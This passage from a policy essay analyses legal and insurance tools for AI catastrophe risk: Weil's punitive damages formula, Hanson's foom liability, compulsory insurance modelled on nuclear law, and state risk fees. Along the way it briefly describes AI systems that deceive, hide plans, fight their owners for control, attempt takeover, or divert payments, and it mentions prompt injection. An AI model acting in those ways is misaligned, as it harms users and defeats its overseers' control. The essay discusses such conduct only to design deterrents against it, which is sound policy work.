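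The economist Robin Hanson had already suggested something similar in Overcoming Bias' *Foom Liability*. "Foom" refers to a scenario in which an AI system improves itself so fast that it escapes control and kills everyone. Hanson thinks that for every such disaster there would be many near misses, in which a system tried and failed to hide its plans or resist its owners. If owners had to pay more for closer misses, their efforts to prevent them would also make the disaster less likely. He is less worried about such a disaster than many others are, and likes the policy partly because it would cost little if the risk turned out to be low.

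### Weil's formula

The punitive damages for one plaintiff, S, are

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

- N is the expected harm that no court could collect, estimated as of the decision to train or release the system.
- CP is the plaintiff's own compensatory damages.
- CT is the total compensable harm to be expected from the system.
- EP is an elasticity. It measures how far precautions against this plaintiff's injury would also reduce the uncollectable harm. If halving the injury also halves the uncollectable harm, EP is 1. If it reduces it by only 10 percent, EP is 0.2.
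- EA is the average of that elasticity over all the compensable harms.

In the earlier example, a developer with $1 trillion faced a 0.2 percent chance of causing a $4 trillion catastrophe, and a $2.5 billion safety measure would halve that chance. Suppose the system also has a 2 percent chance of causing a near miss costing $100 million, or 1 percent with the measure. The uncollectable part of the catastrophe is $3 trillion, so N is 0.2 percent of that, or $6 billion. CT is 2 percent of $100 million, or $2 million. With only one kind of near miss, EP and EA are equal and cancel out. The victims' $100 million is 50 times CT, so they receive 50 times N, or $300 billion.

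| What the developer expects to pay | Without the measure | With the measure | Saving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compensation for near misses | $2 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Punitive damages for near misses | $6 billion | $3 billion | $3 billion |
| Whatever it can pay after a catastrophe | $2 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion |

The measure now saves the developer about $4 billion, as much as it would save one that could pay for the whole catastrophe, so the developer buys it.

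A $300 billion award only works if the developer can pay close to that much. For the measure to be worth buying, the developer would have to be able to pay $2.5 trillion without punitive damages, but only about $227 billion with them. Anthropic's cash, short-term investments and share sale came to about $211 billion, which is slightly too little, but a company can probably still raise money by selling shares after a near miss.

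At least in this example, a court has to base CT on the harm expected before release, so it has to estimate how likely a near miss was. Weil expects CT to be fairly easy to estimate because a court would only have to add up the compensable harm the system had actually done, but that would be a mistake here. The harm actually done is $100 million, so the award would be $6 billion. With a 2 percent chance of paying it, the developer would expect to pay $120 million for a risk worth $6 billion, and it would not buy the measure.

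### Preventing only the near misses

Suppose a second measure, also costing $2.5 billion, halves the chance of a near miss but leaves the catastrophe as likely as before. It might be a filter that blocks familiar kinds of fraud without changing the model's tendency to deceive. The filter would prevent $1 million of expected harm, but if courts awarded $300 billion for every near miss, it would save the developer $3 billion, so the developer would buy it.

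Weil's formula corrects for this through CT. The filter cuts CT to $1 million and leaves N at $6 billion, so the award for each near miss doubles to $600 billion. The developer still expects to pay $6 billion in punitive damages and has no reason to buy the filter. But the correction fails when the award exceeds what the developer can pay. If a better filter cut near misses to 0.1 percent, the formula would give an award of $6 trillion. The developer could pay only $1 trillion, so its expected punitive damages would fall from $6 billion to $1 billion even though the catastrophe would be just as likely.

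The elasticities matter when a system can cause several kinds of near miss. Suppose it has a 1 percent chance of deceiving customers and a 1 percent chance of making billing errors, and either would cost $100 million. Precautions that halved the chance of deception would also halve the risk of catastrophe, while precautions that halved the chance of billing errors would reduce that risk by only 10 percent. The elasticities are therefore 1 and 0.2, with an average of 0.6. The award is $500 billion for deception and $100 billion for billing errors, so the developer has much more reason to reduce deception.

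In reply to a reader, Weil accepts that developers might eliminate the near misses without doing much to prevent the catastrophe. He calls this a Goodhart problem, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed that a measure becomes unreliable once people aim at it. He relies on the elasticities to prevent it, but the formula uses them only to compare one kind of near miss with another. The awards would not change if the elasticities were 0.1 and 0.02, even though preventing either kind would then hardly affect the catastrophe. In the same reply, he limits punitive damages to cases where the cheapest precautions against the small harm would also reduce the large one, a sensible condition that the formula does not include.

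### Whether there will be enough near misses

In the example, near misses are ten times as likely as the catastrophe, so the punitive damages for each one have to cover a tenth of the uncollectable harm. Weil calculates that with 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, punitive damages could cover harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss. With only ten near misses, he thinks punitive damages would probably not motivate developers to reduce the most extreme risks.

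Human extinction is much harder to cover because, at $10 million a life, the loss would be $80,000 trillion. A developer with $1 trillion could cover this only if near misses were 80,000 times as likely as extinction. That is possible if the risk of extinction is one in a million, because the chance of a near miss then needs to be only 8 percent. If the risk is 0.2 percent, no number of near misses is enough, because the expected harm is $160 trillion, more than the developer has. The proposal therefore works best for developers whose systems are already fairly safe.

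A reader of Hanson's post at Overcoming Bias doubted that useful near misses would occur, because either someone would stop the system before it hurt anybody or it would do enough damage to bankrupt the company. The intrusion at Hugging Face suggests that accidents between these extremes do happen, though a jury would still have to decide how likely OpenAI's agents were to do something far worse.

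Very capable systems may give fewer warnings. Filan worried that such a system would either behave well or do something terrible and get away with it. Weil replied that some systems would try to take over and fail, and that others would care only about an immediate goal, such as finishing the drug trial, and would not mind getting caught afterwards. He added that liability can work even if no near misses happen, as long as developers expect them and take precautions to avoid paying. But he acknowledged that if some dangers come without near misses, liability will not give developers enough reason to guard against them. His article in Noema suggests considering approval before release for such dangers, as with new drugs.

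### Reasons to hide a near miss

Ramakrishnan argues that the threat of liability discourages developers from investigating and disclosing the risks of their systems. Large punitive damages would discourage them further. In the example, a developer would save $3 billion in expected punitive damages by concealing half of its near misses. A court could follow the multiplier principle and double the award to $600 billion to make up for the concealed cases, but that would also double what the developer gains by concealing each one.

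The developer would also have less reason to test its models. Weil bases N on what a reasonable person would have estimated with the information the developer "had or reasonably should have had". If a test before release showed that the risk of catastrophe was 0.4 percent rather than 0.2 percent, the award would double. A developer that never ran the test would owe the higher amount only if the plaintiff could show that the developer should have run it. This is fairly easy for a standard test, but very hard for one that nobody has invented yet. Ramakrishnan concludes that government bodies or neutral experts must have the power to ensure that developers investigate the risks properly.

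Punitive damages would distort victims' incentives too. A patient with a $100,000 injury would receive $300 million in punitive damages, which might tempt other people to get hurt on purpose. Weil suggests paying part of the award into an AI safety fund, but this would make secret settlements cheaper. If 99 percent of the $300 billion went to the fund, the victims could gain only $3 billion in punitive damages at trial. The developer could offer them $10 billion to keep quiet, and both sides would be better off than at trial.

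### What a jury would have to estimate

Weil would have experts estimate N by testing the model. For each way the model could cause a catastrophe, one set of tests would estimate the probability that it was capable of causing one, and another would estimate the probability that it would cause one if it could. If those probabilities were 10 percent and 2 percent, the risk would be 0.2 percent, and N would be $6 billion. The total across all the ways tested would be a minimum, because the experts would probably miss some. The estimate must also describe the risk as it looked when the developer acted, so the jury should not lower it because the developer has since withdrawn the model.

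Experts' estimates of these probabilities differ by far more than a factor of ten. If the jury put the risk at a tenth of its true level, it would award $30 billion. For a developer that expected this award, the safety measure would save about $1.3 billion, too little to justify buying it. Weil answers that juries already set damages for pain and suffering with no better evidence.

His point that random jury errors do little damage is less convincing when the awards are this large. Suppose one jury in ten awards $3 trillion and the rest award nothing in punitive damages. The average award is the correct $300 billion, but the developer can pay at most $1 trillion, so it expects to pay only $100 billion per near miss. The safety measure would then save it about $2 billion, too little to make the measure worthwhile.

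The law also undervalues deaths. In almost every American state, relatives can recover what they lost when someone died, but nobody can recover the value of the life to the person who lost it. If courts applied this rule literally, the damages for a quick and painless extinction would be zero, because no relatives would be left. Weil doubts that courts would be so literal, but he wants states to change the rule.

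Hanson's version would leave juries less to decide. The total damages in Overcoming Bias are

D = (M + H) × F^k

where H is the harm to the victims, M and F are numbers that policymakers choose, and k (Hanson writes N) is how many of eight conditions contributed to the harm:

- the system was improving itself;
- it acted as an agent;
- it could do a wide range of tasks;
- it deceived people intentionally;
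- its owner monitored it negligently;
- its values changed greatly;
- it fought its owner for control of itself;
- it stole property that was not its owner's.

Because M is greater than zero, a developer could owe large damages even for a near miss that hurt almost nobody, if it met many of the conditions. Under Weil's formula, by contrast, the award approaches zero as the victims' losses do.

The damages are extremely sensitive to the number of conditions met. Suppose M is $1 million and a $100 million near miss meets four conditions. For the damages to reach $300 billion, F has to be about 7.4. If the jury finds that a fifth condition also applied, the damages rise to about $2.2 trillion, so a dispute over whether the owner had monitored the system carefully could change the damages by almost $2 trillion. Weil objects that many of the conditions are matters of degree and that there is no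 good reason to weight them equally. He would welcome a simple formula that tracked the risk better, but he doesn't think anyone has one yet.

### Constitutional limits

The US Supreme Court has ruled that the constitutional guarantee of due process limits punitive damages. In *BMW v. Gore* (1996), an Alabama court had awarded $2 million in punitive damages to a man who lost $4,000 because BMW sold him a repainted car as new. The Supreme Court found this grossly excessive. It told courts to consider how reprehensible the conduct was, the ratio between the punitive damages and the harm, and the official penalties for similar misconduct. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), it rejected $145 million in punitive damages on top of $1 million in compensation, and said that few awards far above a single-digit ratio would be constitutional.

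Courts regularly reduce awards on these grounds. In 2026, a jury awarded a dismissed hospice employee $5 million in punitive damages and $75,000 in compensation, a ratio of 67 to 1. Ohio Employer Law Blog's *When does $5,000,000 not equal $5,000,000?* (2026) predicts that the punitive award "will never last".

The award in the worked example is 3,000 times the victims' loss. A court that limited punitive damages to nine times the loss would cut the award from $300 billion to $900 million. The safety measure would then save the developer only $9 million in punitive damages.

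The ratio would look much smaller if courts compared the award with the harm the developer had risked. In *TXO v. Alliance* (1993), the Supreme Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages on $19,000 of actual damages, partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost its victim millions. This case is closer to a precedent for Weil's idea than he allows. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court ruled that juries may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant for harming people outside the lawsuit. It also explained that only potential harm to the plaintiff counts. Nearly all of the $3 trillion in the example would fall on other people.

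Weil thinks a statute might solve much of the constitutional problem, because it would warn developers in advance that they could face huge awards. It would not resolve the objection to punishing a company for harm to people outside the lawsuit.

Another approach is to stop treating the money as punishment. *Punitive Damages as Societal Damages* (Sharkey, 2003) argues that part of a punitive award can compensate for harm the defendant did to society beyond the plaintiff. *Punitive Damages Transformed into Societal Damages* (Sharkey, 2021) discusses funds that legislatures, courts or settling parties could create to receive such payments, and suggests that these funds have far-reaching implications for constitutional review. Weil's safety fund would resemble them, except that a near miss leaves no wider group of victims to compensate. If the government owned the fund, the constitutional ban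 on excessive fines might also apply, a question the Supreme Court left open in 1989.

### Courts and legislatures

American courts generally award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct. Ramakrishnan thinks punitive damages might be available under current law if a developer released a model knowing that it was highly likely to malfunction badly. Weil's proposal would also cover developers that were careless, or not careless at all. Weil sees no way for judges to drop the requirement of malice or recklessness for AI alone, so they would have to change it for every kind of case. Polinsky and Shavell argued for doing so in 1998, and Weil does not expect judges to adopt their argument now.

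Legislatures could remove the requirement by statute before the first near miss. Courts can only announce a rule when a case reaches them, which may be too late if AI develops quickly. But when legislatures change tort law, they nearly always make it harder to sue. Weil says many of the state legislators he has spoken to are afraid to oppose the technology companies.

He has continued to promote the idea. Harvard College (2026) advertised a talk in February 2026 in which he would present punitive damages together with strict liability and compulsory insurance. The *Oregon Law Review* is due to publish a retitled version of his paper in 2027. He hopes that legislators will one day be frightened enough to consider banning the training of larger models, and that making developers pay for the risks they take will then seem moderate.

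## Compulsory insurance and state backing for catastrophic losses

A developer may have little money left to pay damages after a catastrophe, but it would pay insurance premiums beforehand. If the law required developers to insure against catastrophes, and insurers charged less for safer systems, a developer would save money by making its system safer even if nothing ever went wrong.

### How a premium could reward precautions

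An insurer that aims to break even on claims charges a premium equal to the probability of a claim times the payout. In the running example, the developer can pay $1 trillion of a $4 trillion catastrophe. The $2.5 billion safety measure cuts the chance of that catastrophe from 0.2 to 0.1 percent, which lowers the developer's expected payment by only $1 billion. If the law also requires the developer to buy $1.5 trillion of insurance, which pays victims once the developer's own money has run out, the break-even premium is $3 billion without the measure and $1.5 billion with it. The measure then saves the developer $2.5 billion in total, which equals its cost.

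| How the insurer sets the premium | Premium without the measure | Premium with the measure | Developer's total saving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| By the true risk | $3 billion | $1.5 billion | $2.5 billion |
| By the risk, but it credits only half of the improvement | $3 billion | $2.25 billion | $1.75 billion |
| At a flat rate | $3 billion | $3 billion | $1 billion |

With a flat premium, victims could collect $2.5 trillion instead of $1 trillion, but the developer would have no more reason to buy the measure than without insurance.

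If the policy covered losses from the first dollar, a flat premium would also weaken the incentive to prevent smaller accidents, because the developer would no longer pay for them. This is moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the loss. Insurers limit it by making customers pay the first part of each loss, inspecting their businesses, and refusing claims from those who broke the policy's conditions.

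Insurance could partly correct for a developer's overconfidence. A developer that estimates the risk at a tenth of its true level thinks the measure saves it only $100 million of its own money. But the premium depends on the insurer's estimate of the risk. If that estimate is right, $2.4 trillion of cover would make the measure worth buying, whatever the developer believes.

These arrangements work only if the developer would be liable for damages. In 2025, a draft report by the Joint California Policy Working Group suggested that insurance alone would make companies bear the costs they cause. Comments on the draft, which the Institute for Law & AI published without endorsing them, argue that insurance probably will not work without liability. A company that never expects to lose a lawsuit has little reason to buy liability insurance, and insurers have little reason to ask about safety if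 they never expect to pay a claim.

The cover in the example is also far larger than any that insurers sell. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) puts the combined surplus of American property and casualty insurers, meaning their assets minus what they owe, at about $1.1 trillion. That surplus already backs policies on the country's homes, cars and factories. He estimates that even the best-insured companies have at most $20 billion of cover, so the developer would need 75 times as much.

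Even if insurers could raise the money, holding it would be expensive. They would need almost the full $1.5 trillion on hand, because this policy pays either nothing or the full amount. The earlier example of a victims' fund used a gap of 4.5 percent a year between borrowing and lending rates. If setting the money aside cost the same percentage, insurers would spend $67.5 billion a year on it, compared with $3 billion of expected claims.

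### What makes a risk uninsurable

A risk is uninsurable if no insurer will cover it at a price that customers will pay. The usual tests are based on eight criteria that the insurance scholar Baruch Berliner listed in 1982. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) reduces them to six, including that losses happen by chance and that both sides accept the premium. Trout cautions that insurability also depends heavily on insurers' appetite for risk. An AI catastrophe meets most of the criteria poorly because of its size, the correlation between losses, the lack of past claims and moral hazard.

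Correlation is a major reason catastrophic losses are hard to insure. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 businesses, each with a 1 percent chance of losing $1 million. If the losses are independent, the insurer expects to pay $10 million, and $20 million in reserve will nearly always be enough. If all 1,000 businesses use the same model and a single fault harms them all, the insurer still expects to pay $10 million, but it has a 1 percent chance of owing $1 billion. Selling more policies to businesses that use the model only increases the possible loss.

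*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that three companies supply the models behind more than 80 percent of AI deployments, so a flaw in one model could cause losses for many policyholders at once. Court rulings can also correlate losses, because one decision that widens developers' duties raises the expected claims on every policy. An AI catastrophe could also reduce insurers' assets just as the claims arrived, because insurers invest in shares and AI companies account for roughly three quarters of the S&P 500's gains since ChatGPT appeared.

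Insurers can learn little about the risk from past claims because the technology changes so quickly. According to Trout and colleagues, the length of the tasks that agents can complete doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, agents could complete tasks eight times as long by the time an annual policy came up for renewal. Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers test systems directly instead of waiting for claims.

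They expect private insurers to offer limited cover for AI catastrophes costing up to about $50 billion, and almost none above that. The faulty CrowdStrike software update that disabled computers around the world in 2024 cost less than that, and the COVID-19 pandemic cost far more. The report's lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which certifies AI agents against its own safety standard and would gain if insurers relied on such standards. That commercial interest would normally favour calling more risks insurable, so the report's pessimism about large catastrophes is more credible.

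### Exclusions and new policies

In 2025 and 2026, insurers mostly tried to reduce their exposure to AI, much of which they had taken on by accident. According to Trout and colleagues, over 90 percent of insurers' exposure to AI agents in March 2026 was in ordinary policies that never mentioned AI, known as silent coverage. Insurers had not charged for this risk and often did not know how much of it they held.

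The Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced clauses in January 2026 that let insurers exclude generative AI from general liability policies. W. R. Berkley, Cincinnati Financial and Philadelphia Insurance filed their own exclusions. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) cites a report that state regulators had approved more than 80 percent of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damages. The think tank describes insurance as "regulating by withdrawal", because many businesses will not take on activities they cannot insure.

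Excluding AI from insurance policies may slow its use, but an exclusion applies to careful and careless businesses alike, so it doesn't reward safety. It also mainly affects deployers. It removes little cover for catastrophes because, according to Trout, existing policies almost always exclude war-like acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure.

Some insurers have started to cover AI explicitly, either through an addition to a cyber policy, often with a low limit, or through a separate policy for losses such as false outputs and leaked data. Trout and colleagues put the highest limit on the separate policies at $50 million and call them expensive and often narrow. They think businesses could buy billions of dollars of cover by 2030 if insurers shared data and agreed on standards. But they advise insurers to exclude, for now, losses that start with a failure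 at the company supplying the model. This would leave deployers without cover when the developer was most clearly at fault.

Insurers' prices reflect their uncertainty. Trout reports that cyber insurance typically costs between 0.05 and 0.5 percent of the policy limit per year, and insurance against errors by technology companies between 0.3 and 3 percent. After talking with insurers, he expects coverage for AI catastrophes to cost 6 to 10 percent, with limits of a few hundred million dollars. He doubts the market would offer much more than $500 million. At 6 percent, the $1.5 trillion of cover in the example would cost $90 billion a year. Most of that price would reflect the insurer's ignorance and the cost of its capital, and a safety measure that the insurer could not evaluate would not reduce either.

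### The nuclear precedent

Nuclear power had a similar problem in the 1950s. Electric utilities did not want to build reactors without insurance, and insurers would not cover the worst accidents. Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act, which divides the cost of an accident into layers. The current figures for these layers come from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American reactors.

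| Layer | Who pays | Amount |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Primary | The operator's insurer | $500 million per site |
| Secondary | Every large reactor's operator, after the accident | Up to $158 million per reactor, or about $15 billion from 95 reactors |
| Surcharge | The same operators, if the damage exceeds the first two layers | Up to 5 percent more, or about $7.9 million per reactor |
| Anything further | Undecided | Congress must consider whether to provide more relief |

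The American Nuclear Society puts the total at approximately $16.1 billion per accident. The primary layer rose from $450 million to $500 million at the start of 2024. The statute ties the requirement for large reactors to the maximum liability insurance available from private sources, so the size of this layer depends on what insurers will sell rather than on how much harm a reactor could do.

The Act also channels liability to the operator. The operator's insurance pays even if a supplier or builder caused the accident. Victims therefore do not have to work out which company was at fault, and insurers do not have to set aside money for several companies over the same accident. In exchange, the Act caps the industry's liability at roughly $16 billion, which is in effect a subsidy to nuclear power.

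The primary layer seems to encourage prevention. A pool called American Nuclear Insurers sends engineers to inspect each site and can add a surcharge to the premium. Trout reports that the pool's ratings of individual plants correlate with the regulator's findings and with the industry's own safety index. A 1992 review of actual accidents found that insurers had also estimated the overall risk much more accurately than the leading government study. Their 1981 premiums implied one serious accident in about 400 years of running a reactor, while the study had estimated one in 20,000 years. However, after adjusting for inflation, the pool offers little more cover than it did in 1957.

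The secondary layer gives an individual operator a much weaker incentive. All large reactors share this cost equally (Congressional Research Service, 2025), so an operator with one reactor that causes $15 billion of damage pays the same $158 million as an operator that did nothing wrong, or about 1 percent of the layer. But every operator has a reason to worry about the others. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and shares lessons from accidents. Members of the industry's non-profit mutual insurer, which they own, must belong to the institute. In one case, the institute told a utility's board and the regulator about warnings that management had ignored, and the utility's chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

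Trout and colleagues credit this system with a sharp fall in serious incidents. It probably helped, but government regulation also changed after Three Mile Island, and operators had another strong reason to be careful. A meltdown destroys the operator's own reactor, as had just happened at Three Mile Island, whereas an AI developer keeps its model even if the model helps a stranger make a biological weapon.

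The comparison has other weaknesses. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) calls civilian nuclear power the most direct parallel to frontier AI among the industries it examines, but says the sources and likelihood of an AI catastrophe are less clear. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) predicts disputes over what counts as an "AI incident" that insurance should cover. There is also no agreed test for whether a model will deceive its overseers, whereas a nuclear inspector can measure radiation and check a valve against its design.

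The size of the potential losses is also a problem. The entire nuclear scheme would cover 0.4 percent of a $4 trillion catastrophe. If five AI developers shared a $1.5 trillion layer of losses equally, each would owe $300 billion, more than the roughly $211 billion in cash and short-term investments that Anthropic had after its share sale.

### Strict, limited and exclusive liability

Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposes a version of the nuclear rules for what he calls Critical AI Occurrences, events that cause or easily could have caused catastrophic losses. A statute might define them by the size of the loss, the type of technical failure, or the target and method of an attack, such as one on critical infrastructure. The developer would be strictly liable for these events. Its liability would also be exclusive, meaning victims could sue only the developer,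 so insurers could concentrate their money on one policy. Liability would be capped so that insurers would know the most they could lose.

Trout argues that capping liability weakens deterrence only a little, because bankruptcy already limits what a developer can lose. He would set the cap well above what developers could pay on their own and require them to carry insurance up to that amount. He thinks a cap much higher than about $200 billion would lead developers to scale back their activity without making them more careful.

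The $200 billion figure is now slightly less than Anthropic's cash and short-term investments alone, so it would no longer be well above what a leading developer could pay. In the example, a $200 billion cap would cut what the safety measure saves the developer with $1 trillion from $1 billion to $0.2 billion. If a higher cap led developers to train or release fewer dangerous systems, that would be an advantage to anyone who agrees with Weil that negligence law lets them release too many.

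In his 2025 paper, Trout examines when insurers prevent more harm than their cover causes through moral hazard. He expects them to do best with rare catastrophes that hurt people other than a company's customers, because customers already push companies to make products safe. He would require only the few leading developers to carry insurance, and only for named catastrophes, with limits of about $2 billion or more. Insurers could not exclude biological weapons or infrastructure failures. Developers could not use a captive, an insurance subsidiary that covers only its parent, because it would have little reason to challenge its owner.

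He wants one insurer to cover all these developers. When insurers compete, one that pays for safety research also reduces its rivals' claims, and a customer that has become safer can switch insurers. Developers could form a mutual, as nuclear operators did. If they refused, the government could force commercial insurers to create a joint pool, which would probably charge more. He also prefers strict liability here. Under negligence, courts judge a developer largely by industry practice, so an insurer with a monopoly could reduce its claims by keeping the industry's standards low.

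Yet $2 billion of cover barely reduces the developer's net cost of safety in the example. At 10 percent of cover, the premium would be $200 million. Even if the safety measure halved the premium, the developer would save only $100 million toward a cost of $2.5 billion. The measure would also reduce the insurer's expected claims by only $2 million, so a mutual that considered only its claims would not ask its members to spend $2.5 billion on it.

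Trout expects insurance to help by correcting overconfidence, sharing safety research and protecting the industry's reputation, so his case does not depend on the premium. He doubts that insurance would do much about the limited assets of the largest developers. A serious accident at one developer could lead to regulation of all of them, so a mutual insurer owned by the developers would have more to lose than the policy limit. If developers could not legally operate without cover, the mutual's threat to withdraw it would also be powerful, but the mutual would then work much like a licensing authority owned by the developers it licenses.

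### Critics of regulation by insurance

Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz set out the main objections in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022). As Trout summarises the critics, insurers often fail to control moral hazard, underprice cover to win customers, and help policyholders avoid liability through box-ticking or hiding information. Abraham and Schwarcz also point out that when an insurer makes its customers safer, rivals can take the benefit by offering those customers a lower price. A compulsory scheme with a single insurer answers this last objection fairly well, but it does not ensure that the insurer knows which precautions work.

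Schwarcz and the cybersecurity scholar Josephine Wolff apply these doubts to AI in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (2025). They draw on cyber insurance to argue that making developers pay for all harm may not be the best way to promote safety, and they make a related case in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025). According to Trout, they expect insurers to find it very hard to judge how risky each AI company is, and to set premiums mainly by easily checked facts such as its size and the industries it serves.

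If they are right, the premium will be close to the flat one in the table, and any discount for taking the safety measure will not cover its cost. Trout replies that a crude premium can still discourage a developer from releasing a dangerous system. In the example, the developer with $1 trillion expected to make $3 billion by releasing the system without the measure, and a flat $3 billion premium would wipe out that profit. But the same premium would discourage the release of a safe system of the same size just as much.

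His other reply is that insurers can require particular precautions even when they can't price them. Cyber insurers, for example, often refuse to cover a company that does not use multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. An AI insurer could similarly require protection against prompt injection, in which hidden instructions in a web page or document take over an agent. This seems likely to work for familiar security problems, but an insurer can't require a method of preventing deception that researchers haven't found yet.

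The record of cyber insurance supports both sides. The NotPetya attack caused $3 billion of insured losses in 2017, yet American cyber insurers paid out only 32.4 percent of their premiums in claims that year, so they had evidently charged enough overall. As Trout acknowledges, that doesn't mean they had charged riskier customers more, and strict limits and exclusions protected them from the worst losses.

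He concludes that insurers price dangers well only when they have thought of them. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers included terrorism in ordinary commercial policies at no extra charge. The attacks cost them $32.5 billion, and the price of a given amount of cover at Chicago's O'Hare Airport then rose more than 275-fold. An AI developer would probably have paid nothing extra either for a danger from its system that no insurer had imagined.

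### Cover that rises with dangerous capabilities

Weil would base the amount of compulsory cover on what a model can do. In a hypothetical schedule, a developer might need $1 billion of cover for a model that can find weaknesses in software, $20 billion for one that can break into networks by itself, and $1.5 trillion for one that could help someone start a pandemic. The developer would have to get the cover before releasing the model.

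Trout estimates that commercial insurance is available only up to about $20 billion, so the highest requirement would in practice ban the model unless investors provided the rest. Weil accepts this result, but Trout writes that stopping AI development because nobody sells the insurance would be a "pyrrhic victory".

Tying the required insurance cover to a model's dangerous abilities would prevent some harm even if insurers never learned to price safety. A developer could avoid the highest requirement by removing dangerous biology from the training data or by delaying release. It could also avoid the requirement by testing badly, so someone else would have to run the tests. Two models with the same abilities would need the same cover even if one reliably refused to misuse them. Only a lower premium could reward that refusal, and insurers would have to know how to price safety to offer one.

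Even the highest insurance requirement might not fully compensate victims. In Noema, Weil says that if a system killed a million people, the damages would exceed any plausible insurance policy. At $10 million a life, the damages would be $10 trillion.

### Catastrophe bonds

Insurers can pass part of a risk to investors through catastrophe bonds. Investors put up money, which a separate fund holds, and receive interest plus a share of the premium. If a defined catastrophe happens before the bond matures, the fund uses their money to pay claims. Otherwise, the investors get it back.

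Investors in catastrophe bonds put up the full amount in advance, so the money is already there for victims, but this also makes the bonds expensive. Trout and colleagues report that the bonds supply only about 0.5 percent of the cover in the cyber insurance market. AI bonds might be harder to sell than most. Investors like catastrophe bonds partly because hurricanes and earthquakes have little to do with share prices, but an AI catastrophe could also crash the stock market.

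Some writers hope the bonds would also encourage prevention, because their price would reflect how safe investors think a developer is. This signal would be faint, because the safety measure lowers the annual chance of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. It should therefore lower the return investors demand by about the same amount, which ordinary movements in interest rates could easily hide. Trout and colleagues add that investors know far less than developers do, so somebody would still have to assess each system before anyone could price the bond. The developer would save money only if it paid the return itself and could issue a new bond on better terms after improving the system.

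### The state as insurer of last resort

Governments usually end up paying for part of a disaster, whether or not they promised to, because they find it hard to refuse to help the victims or rescue an essential industry. After the September 11 attacks in 2001, insurers withdrew terrorism cover, which grounded flights and stopped construction projects until governments stepped in. The United States then created a programme that shares large terrorism losses with insurers. Trout and colleagues call it a straight subsidy and cite evidence that it has led to moral hazard.

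A free government guarantee for AI would compensate victims without making developers more careful. If a catastrophe would bankrupt a developer anyway, the guarantee would not reduce its incentive to take care unless it came with a liability cap that protected assets the developer would otherwise have lost. The guarantee could also attract lenders and customers to a risky developer by assuring them that someone would pay for the losses.

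*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes charging developers for the guarantee. Anyone training a model above a certain size would pay a fee for each training run, based on the estimated risk of disasters that no private insurer would cover. In the example, the state would cover the $3 trillion that the developer could not pay, and the fee would be $6 billion without the safety measure and $3 billion with it. Taking the measure would therefore save the developer $3 billion in fees, in addition to the $1 billion of its own money at stake, for the full $4 billion.

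The state would not need to hold $3 trillion, because the fee acts as a tax on risk. It changes the developer's decision even if the government could never pay the victims. In theory, it could therefore cover human extinction, which no other form of insurance can. On the earlier figures, the fee would be $80 billion for a one-in-a-million chance of extinction and $160 trillion, effectively a ban, for a 0.2 percent chance.

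Trout prefers this fee to Weil's punitive damages because the developer would know the cost in advance and could see which risks to reduce. He suspects that companies facing punitive damages might find good lawyers a more reliable investment than safety measures. The fee also doesn't depend on a near miss happening first. Setting it still requires a good estimate of the risk, which he would get from a regular survey of experts, including the developers.

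The survey would use the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method the psychologist Drazen Prelec published in 2004. Each expert gives an answer and also predicts how the others will answer. The method pays more for answers that are more common than the group predicted. If experts predict that 15 percent of the group will put a risk above 0.1 percent, and 30 percent actually do, those who gave that answer earn a bonus. In theory, experts earn the most by answering honestly, as long as most of the others do too. Developers would have a reason to understate the risk, so Trout suggests ignoring a developer's answers when setting its own fee and ensuring that most respondents are independent. He accepts that the method needs more testing. It can reveal what experts believe, but if they all misjudge the risk, the fee will be wrong.

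The AI fee he recommends also shares a flaw he criticises in the old federal indemnity fees for nuclear plants. Those fees depended only on a plant's maximum power, so an operator could not lower them by running the plant more safely. His fee would depend on the computing power used in training, adjusted for better algorithms, and his sample survey question is about the risk from any model of a given size. A fee set that way would discourage large training runs but would not reward a developer for taking the $2.5 billion measure. He does mention individual fees, but to set them the survey would have to cover each developer's safeguards, which outside experts may know little about.

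The revenue would help pay for safety research through quadratic funding, a way of matching private contributions. The total a project receives is the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions:

(√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

The formula favours projects that many developers support. The government adds nothing if one developer gives $4 million, but adds $12 million if four developers give $1 million each, bringing the project's total to $16 million.

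In the earlier example, a $6 billion research project would have saved each of four developers $4 billion, but none of them would pay for it alone. Under this formula, they could fund it by giving $375 million each, with the government adding $4.5 billion. A developer could easily cheat the formula by splitting its contribution among several front companies to get a larger match. Trout accepts that the scheme would need defences against fraud and collusion. The fees would also have to fall when the research succeeded, or the developers would gain nothing by contributing.

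## Whether liability rewards alignment work before deployment

Damages, insurance premiums and risk fees give a developer a reason to spend money on reducing what it expects to pay. It can spend that money on alignment, the work of making a model reliably pursue what its developers and users intend, even when nobody is watching. But it can often save more by restricting what the model can do or by making itself harder to sue.

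### Three ways to lower expected damages

Suppose an agent that pays a company's bills sometimes diverts money to the wrong accounts. The developer could do alignment work until the agent stopped trying to divert money. It could contain and monitor the agent, for example by capping each payment and having a second model check every transfer. Or it could seek legal protection by warning customers that the agent makes mistakes, forbidding them to use it for large payments, and saying nothing about the failures it finds. The ban would prevent some losses if customers obeyed it, and would still help the developer in court if they didn't.

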